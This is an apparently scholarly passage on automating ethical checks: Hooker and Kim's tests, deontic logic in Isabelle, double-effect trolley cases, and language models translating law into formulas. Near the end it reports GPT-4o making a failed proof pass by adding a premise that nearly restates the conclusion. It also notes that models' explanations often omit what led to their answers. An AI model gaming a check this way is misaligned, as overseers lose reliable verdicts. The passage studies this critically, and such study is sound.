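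The objection also limits the use of polls. Kim and colleagues proposed their poll about theft only as a first approximation, and admitted that popular opinion can be irrational. A designer who treated the poll as final would infer what people ought to believe from what they do believe, which is another form of the naturalistic fallacy.

### Who chooses the predicates?

Someone has to write a plan down before it can be tested. Hooker and Kim require the plan to be as general as the agent's real reasoning, which is supposed to make its content a question of fact and also limits how far it can be tailored to pass. But their example of a driver who joins a main road without waiting for a gap changed between papers. In 2018, one of the driver's reasons was that people in that part of the world consider this acceptable, and the plan passed the generalization test because the practice was already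 general there. By 2021 they had dropped that reason, and local opinion mattered through the utility test instead.

Which of these versions is true of a human driver is a factual question, because it depends on whether the driver would still pull in where people disapprove. But a designer deciding how a car should behave can choose either version, and facts about traffic don't determine which reasons the car ought to respond to.

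The act also needs a description. "Turns on the siren" and "signals an emergency that doesn't exist" can both be true of the same ambulance. The second draws attention to the deception, and deciding that the deception is what matters about the act looks like a moral judgment. Someone also has to decide which facts are worth collecting, as Singh had to choose which factual premises to write down.

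This refutes the claim that ethics contributes only three formulas and observation can do the rest. It doesn't show that observation supplies principles, since we can't learn from a survey that the deception is what matters. Ethics and observation can still be kept apart, but ethics has to contribute more than Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

### Person, consent and harm

McDonald thinks Kim and colleagues draw too sharp a line between fact and value. In their plan, neural networks could gather the facts, and the ethical principles would then apply to them. McDonald replies that even a system that could always tell humans from other things wouldn't recognize a *person* in the moral sense. Philosophers disagree about what a person is. Kant emphasized the ability to govern oneself by moral rules, while Harry Frankfurt emphasized having desires about one's own desires. Peter Singer would count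 some other animals as persons and exclude some human beings.

A newborn baby has no plans yet but will probably have many later. Observation can establish both facts, but not whether the later plans count now. McDonald raises this problem about Kant's ban on using people merely as means, but it also affects the autonomy test, which protects the plans of other agents. If the baby's later plans don't count now, the test gives the baby no protection. Hooker and Kim could still separate ethics from observation, though at a different point, by adding an ethical premise that future plans count and leaving the rest to observation.

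Consent is harder to separate into ethics and observation. In the nursing home example, Consent(b) meant that the patient had given informed consent, which requires understanding and realistic alternatives. Someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough and which alternatives are realistic. A designer could replace the word with conditions we can check, for example that the patient can explain the policy and could have moved to another home at the same price. The claim that these conditions are enough for consent would then be a separate ethical premise. Harm can similarly be split into effects, such as pain or a broken leg, and a judgment of how bad they are.

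Separating ethics from observation matters because a single word can combine the two. Singer discusses an invented verb, "to flurg", which means to do something one ought not to do in front of children. From "Lauren is in front of children" it follows that Lauren ought not to flurg. Singer compares the word to "obnoxious", which plausibly combines a description, such as being loud, with the judgment that one ought not to be that way. If a database uses "harmful" or "consented" in this way, it contains moral judgments even though it looks like a list of facts.

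Some philosophers deny that we can always separate ethics from observation. John McDowell argued that someone who didn't share, or at least understand, the outlook behind a moral term might be unable to tell which new cases it applies to. If the same is true of consent, no list of observable conditions will match it exactly, and whoever records the facts will have to make moral judgments.

The problem is practical if a neural network assigns the predicates their truth values. Suppose engineers train it on thousands of conversations that people have labelled as consent or not consent. It learns those people's moral judgments, including their prejudices, and passes them to the autonomy test as facts. The formula hasn't changed, but some of the ethical judgment now comes from the training data. Designers can reduce this by giving the labellers explicit conditions and defending those conditions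 as ethical premises. If McDowell is right, though, the labellers will still meet cases that the conditions don't settle.

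## Having a machine carry out the check

In the position paper in Nerode and Liu's volume, Hooker separates the ethical check from the machine that acts. A self-driving car would contain only production rules, such as "if a pedestrian is in the road ahead, brake". A separate program, which Hooker calls a metasystem, would put each rule's conditions and act into the ethical formulas and check whether the resulting test propositions are true. It would do this offline, using machine learning to determine the facts.

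With this design, a car approaching a junction never has to work out what a rational agent could believe. The metasystem could spend a week on one rule, and people could read the results before releasing the car. But the verdicts can go out of date. A rule for pulling into traffic may pass the utility test while other drivers make room and fail it once they no longer do, so the designer has to repeat the check when people's habits change, even if the code stays the same.

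Hooker adds that the metasystem could collect the test propositions into an "ethical test set" and check that they are logically consistent. This check can miss rules that would defeat each other, because their test propositions can still both be true.

Suppose a company makes ambulances that use the siren in emergencies and cars that ignore sirens when the passenger is late. If every ambulance had the first rule, drivers would still give way, so it passes the generalization test. The second rule may pass too, because late passengers would still save time by ignoring sirens if everyone did it. But if the whole town had both rules, sirens would save much less time. To catch this, the metasystem would have to test both rules as universal in a single formula and check whether the reasons for each would still hold on some occasions. It can't require all the reasons to hold at once, because some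 rules, such as one for red lights and one for green lights, never apply at the same moment.

### Putting a logic inside a theorem prover

A metasystem needs software that can reason with quantified modal formulas. Writing a new theorem prover for every logic would take too long, so in their LogiKEy framework, Benzmüller and colleagues translate each logic into higher-order logic, whose quantifiers can range over properties and functions as well as individuals. Isabelle, the proof assistant that Singh used, already works in higher-order logic.

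The main idea is to treat a proposition as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. "It is raining" becomes the function that returns true for the rainy worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues needed only about thirty lines of code for system E, a dyadic deontic logic by Lennart Åqvist. Here are the main lines in slightly simplified notation, where "λw." means "the function that takes a world w and returns":

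1. **i** is the type of possible worlds.
2. **σ = i ⇒ bool**. A proposition is a function from worlds to true or false.
3. **¬S ≡ λw. ¬S(w)**. "Not S" is true at a world if S is false there.
4. **S → T ≡ λw. (S(w) ⟶ T(w))**. The short arrow belongs to the deontic logic, and the long one is Isabelle's own if-then.
5. **∀x S(x) ≡ λw. ∀x. S(x)(w)**. "Everyone is S" is true at a world if each individual is S there.
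6. **□S ≡ λw. ∀v. S(v)**. S is necessary if it is true at every world.
7. **v R x** means that world v is at least as good as world x. The code leaves open which worlds are better.
8. **opt(S) ≡ λv. (S(v) ∧ ∀x. (S(x) ⟶ v R x))**. This picks out the best worlds where S is true.
9. **O(T | S) ≡ λw. (opt(S) ⊆ T)**. T ought to hold given S if T is true at all the best S-worlds.
10. **⌊S⌋ ≡ ∀w. S(w)**. S is valid if it is true at every world.

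In Chisholm's puzzle, Jones ought to say nothing if he stays at home. After the translation, this rule becomes an ordinary statement about which worlds are at least as good as others, so Isabelle can work on it without special rules for "ought". A tool called Sledgehammer passes the problem to several automatic provers, and another called Nitpick looks for a model in which the statement is true or a countermodel in which it is false.

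Line 8 causes a problem when the only S-worlds are two that can't be compared. Neither is at least as good as the other, so opt(S) is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so O(T | S) is true for every T. A metasystem could then report that a driver ought to brake and also ought not to.

Hooker and Kim's generalization formula would fit into the same framework if we gave it the possible-worlds semantics sketched earlier. It needs two more definitions:

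- **◇_a S ≡ λw. ∃v. (B(w, a, v) ∧ S(v))**, where B(w, a, v) means that a, reasoning well at w, can't rule out v.
- **P(S) ≡ λv. ∃u. (N(v, u) ∧ S(u))**, where N(v, u) means that u is physically possible given how things are at v.

We would also need a predicate for each agent's plans and an axiom that agents carry them out. The utility test would be no harder to write, since higher-order logic can express "for every alternative act" directly. But we couldn't use Isabelle to determine whether the liar's plan passes without adding facts about listeners.

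### What the prover does with a broken rule

Benzmüller and colleagues tried the framework on European data-protection law. In their example, a company holds data about a man called Peter:

1. The company ought to process the data lawfully.
2. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
3. If it has processed the data lawfully, it ought to keep them, because of an agreement with the customer.
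4. It has processed the data unlawfully.

These four statements have the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle. In standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no model of them, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. From the contradiction, the provers also derived that somebody ought to kill Mary. In system E, Nitpick found a model of the four statements and a countermodel to the claim that somebody ought to kill Mary.

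System E can still produce bad advice for the company. Just as Jones still ought to say that he is coming, the company still has an unconditional obligation to keep the data, although it has already broken the law and now has to erase them. To get the right answer, whoever writes the query has to know to ask what the company ought to do *given* that it processed the data unlawfully.

Input/output logic offers another way to keep a conflict from spreading. It treats norms as pairs of a condition and a result, such as (pedestrian on the crossing, stop) and (green light, don't stop). Farjami (2024), in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning*, extends LogiKEy to logics of this kind. Some of them lack the rule that combines two results into one, so a program can derive "stop" and "don't stop" separately without deriving the contradiction "stop and don't stop", though it still has to choose between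 them.

The most ambitious proof in LogiKEy is of an argument much like Hooker and Kim's. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that every such agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked the argument in Isabelle, which also helped them find and fix some minor problems in it. In outline:

1. I act for some purpose, so that purpose is good from my point of view.
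2. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose whatever, so they are necessary goods for me.
3. I therefore ought to pursue them.
4. Other people ought not to interfere with them, so I have a right to them.
5. The same reasoning applies to every agent who acts for a purpose.

A sceptic would question the third and fourth steps. In the formal version, they follow from axioms about goodness, about freedom and well-being, and about interference. Isabelle guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but a sceptic can still reject the axioms. The check is still useful because it shows exactly which assumptions to argue about. Hooker and Kim's argument for the autonomy test has a similar gap between "I want to carry out my plans" and "I may not block yours", and formalizing it would require stating the missing premise.

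### Double effect and the trolley

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute built a checker for a different ethical principle, the doctrine of double effect. It concerns acts with both good and bad effects, such as giving a dying patient a painkiller that may shorten the patient's life. In the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, set out to automate, an act complies if and only if:

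1. the act is not forbidden in itself;
2. its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount;
3. the agent intends good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the act.

They wrote these conditions in the *deontic cognitive event calculus*. An event calculus is a logic for working out what is true at each moment after a series of events. Theirs also has modal operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a given time.

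The fourth condition needs a definition of "means". To decide whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still happens. The program was tested on two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push that person in front of the trolley, which stops it. When the formulas mentioning that person are deleted, switching still saves the two in the first case, but nothing stops the trolley in the second, so the program counts the death in the second case as a means.

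| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check the fourth condition | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result | complies | fails the fourth condition |

Checking for prohibitions and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. These times are short enough for a metasystem that works offline, but probably too long for a car that has to brake.

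The program relies on a prover designed to avoid invalid conclusions about what people believe. Suppose Anna believes that the masked man is a thief, and the masked man is her father. An ordinary prover that treats "believes" like any other predicate may swap one description for the other and conclude that Anna believes her father is a thief. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe how their prover avoids this by "shadowing". It replaces each statement about belief or obligation with a single meaningless symbol and passes the result to an ordinary prover. If that fails, it applies the special rules for belief and obligation, adds whatever they produce, and tries again. It stops when it has a proof or when the rules produce nothing new. As of 2019, they had not yet proved that this procedure finds only correct proofs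 and misses none.

The two trolley verdicts agree with most people's judgments, but they depend heavily on the modellers' choices. The modellers specified that the agent ought to save the two people, and the program derived the agent's intention from that duty. They also left out the fifth condition because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute. The generalization test requires this kind of reasoning too, since it depends on what would happen if everyone had the plan.

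Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition of a means is also too broad. They admit that it becomes less intuitive when the same object is involved in both effects. This often happens in medicine. Suppose an operation leaves a scar and the patient later recovers. If we delete the patient, there is no recovery, so the scar counts as a means to recovery and the operation fails the fourth condition.

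As in Olson's logic, missing information counts in favour of the act. The program assumes that an act isn't forbidden, and that a bad effect isn't intended, unless it can derive otherwise. If the modellers forgot to state that the agent hates the person on the side track, the program would still classify switching as compliant.

For this reason, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access to the intentions of any system they check, and say that they can't verify a complete black box. They considered asking the system what it intends, but that relies on an honest answer, and when language models explain their answers, they often leave out what led to them. Hooker and Kim avoid this difficulty by testing the designer's reasons, though someone still has to find out what those reasons are.

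### From ordinary language to formulas

In all these examples, experts wrote the formulas by hand. Encoding law this way is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experienced person manages four or five pages a day. Researchers therefore now use language models to translate legal texts into formulas.

Horner and colleagues had several OpenAI and DeepSeek models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, translate part of an Australian code on how telephone companies must handle complaints. The models translated it into defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can conflict and a ranking determines which one applies. The results were compared with 52 rules written by experts. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code produced 45 rules, 36 of which had the same conditions and conclusion as an expert's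 rule. The models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in this comparison.

Rules that a model leaves out can matter more than the ones it gets wrong. One passage allows a company to close a complaint if the customer consents or if the company has complied with certain other clauses. In one attempt, a model included these permissions but left out the general rule that the company must otherwise keep the complaint open. A checker that permits whatever it can't prove forbidden would then let the company close any complaint.

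Agreement with experts is also an unreliable standard, because experts disagree. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a common vocabulary, between 26% and 53% matched in meaning. So most of the early disagreement probably came from the choice of predicates, which also affects the result of Hooker and Kim's tests.

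*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking the final answer to each question instead of the formulas. Its 6,232 tasks cover American federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and let a solver work out the answer. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B on a smaller set of hard questions.

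o3 had the best score on the hard tax calculations, at 44.4%. On baggage fees, it got 90.8% right when the prompt included worked examples of the translation, but only 18.5% without them and 37.8% when it answered directly. A designer who tried only one of these prompts could badly misjudge what the model can do.

Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in Prolog programs by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 for questions that they got wrong on every attempt. These are the shares when the prompt included worked examples:

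| | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong numbers | Programming bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| Baggage fees | – | – | 100% | – |
| Housing law | 96.8% | – | – | 3.2% |
| Immigration appeals | 42.6% | 11.5% | – | 42.3% |

The solver ran the programs correctly. The mistakes, including numerical ones such as a wrong threshold for a tax allowance, were in the programs the model had written.

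A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), put the rules in a file that the models could search with ordinary computer commands, instead of putting everything in the prompt. GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% on the hard tax calculations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. Open models got worse. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and every open model fell almost to zero on baggage fees. The ten-minute limit may explain some of the drop, since a model that ran out of time scored nothing, and some open models used about four times as much text as the stronger ones.

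Much stronger models than these have since come out, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The kinds of error are probably more lasting, since a better model can still pick the wrong rule.

### Repairing a failed proof

A language model can also use failed proofs to correct its work. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 103 short arguments, many about medical ethics. Each model translated the premises, explanation and conclusion into logic, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and could revise the explanation, up to three times. The researchers used LogiKEy to repeat this with four logics.

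GPT-4o did best with KD, another name for standard deontic logic, reaching a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). Both models did poorly with first-order logic, although they made fewer syntax errors in it. KD also produced the proof that somebody ought to kill Mary, so a logic that a language model uses well can still fail when someone violates a rule.

An explanation can also count as "valid" only because a model added a premise to it. In one case, a severely confused patient with a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The explanation is that the refusal isn't an autonomous decision, so it gives no reason against treatment, while the reason for treatment remains. Isabelle couldn't derive from this that you ought to treat the patient. With KD, GPT-4o repaired the proof by adding the premise that you ought to treat a patient when saving their life matters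 most and the reason against treatment no longer counts.

This premise is plausible, but it nearly restates the conclusion. A model that may add premises until the proof works can justify nearly anything, as long as the premises don't contradict each other. In Hooker's design this would be a serious fault, because the metasystem could add the missing ethical premises without anyone deciding that it should. If a metasystem repairs its own proofs, it should be free to correct a formula that misstates the plan, but it should ask a person before adding a premise about what ought to be done.

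### Is proof or translation the harder part?

AI systems proved many new results in mathematics in 2026, often with code that lets a computer check the proof. The proofs in this field are tiny by comparison. The trolley cases took seconds and the data-protection contradiction took milliseconds, on software from before 2020. Larger rule bases may require harder proofs, but I doubt that these checkers are limited by proving power.

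Translation is a bigger obstacle, since a correct proof of the wrong formula doesn't show whether the action meets the rule. Mathematicians have this problem too, but they mostly share their definitions. Hooker and Kim's step of writing down the plan requires the agent's actual reasons, stated as generally as the agent holds them, and these may not be written anywhere. A model that accurately translates "the ambulance uses its siren to arrive sooner" into a formula has still misstated the plan if the designer would have accepted the same rule for a private car, because the designer's reason is then more general than the sentence.

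Even a perfect translation leaves open the hardest question in Hooker and Kim's tests, which is whether the test proposition is true. In the siren example, a careful person could write the one-line proposition in a few minutes, but it might take years to find out whether drivers would still give way if every ambulance used its siren on every trip.

### Can a machine judge what is rational to believe?

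McDonald argued in 2022 that a machine can't apply these tests because it would have to judge which beliefs are rational and imagine a world in which everyone had the same plan. This is out of date as a claim about what machines can produce. Language models readily describe what might happen if every ambulance used its siren all the time, and GPT-4's predictions of people's average reactions in survey experiments were close to the actual results.

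It is less clear how far to trust such estimates. The benchmarks above don't test a model's ability to make them, because the researchers supply the rules and the facts, including the laws of the trolley's motion in the trolley cases. A better test would ask a model for probabilities about the effects of practices that spread after its training data ended, such as how shoppers reacted when most of a town's shops began to charge for bags. If events it gave an 80% chance happened about 80% of the time, its estimates would be *well calibrated*, and a designer would have some reason to rely on them.

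Hooker's design makes McDonald's objection less pressing because the metasystem doesn't have to do all this alone. A model could propose what would happen in the imagined world and list the evidence, and people could correct it before the rule went into a car. A robot that invented new plans while operating wouldn't have this help.

### Checks on the checker

Before trusting a metasystem's verdicts, a designer could run four checks.

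1. **Consistency.** Ask for a model of the rules and facts before asking for any verdict. If there is none, the system can prove anything. Then look at the model to see whether anyone in it acts on the plan. In Singh's printed system nobody ever did, and that was enough to prohibit every well-formed maxim.
2. **Countermodels.** For each verdict, look for a countermodel to it and another to its opposite. If both exist, the facts supplied don't settle the question. If the system finds neither a proof nor a countermodel, it should report "undecided". Benzmüller and colleagues mention a logic that needs infinite models, while Isabelle's tools search only finite ones, so an empty search proves nothing.
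3. **Paraphrases.** Describe the same plan in several ways, such as "use the siren whenever it saves time", "never drive without the siren if that would be slower" and "turn the siren off only when it makes no difference to the arrival time". If the verdicts differ, at least one translation is wrong or the descriptions aren't equivalent, and a person has to find out which.
4. **Cases with agreed answers.** Keep a collection of plans that people have already worked through by hand, and run it again after every change. It should include harmless plans, such as giving correct change or calling a friend to cheer her up, which Singh's eight tests lacked. Hooker and Kim don't accept intuitions as evidence for a principle, but they could still use this check. Its purpose is to find mistakes in the program, so the agreed answers can come from applying their own formulas carefully on paper.
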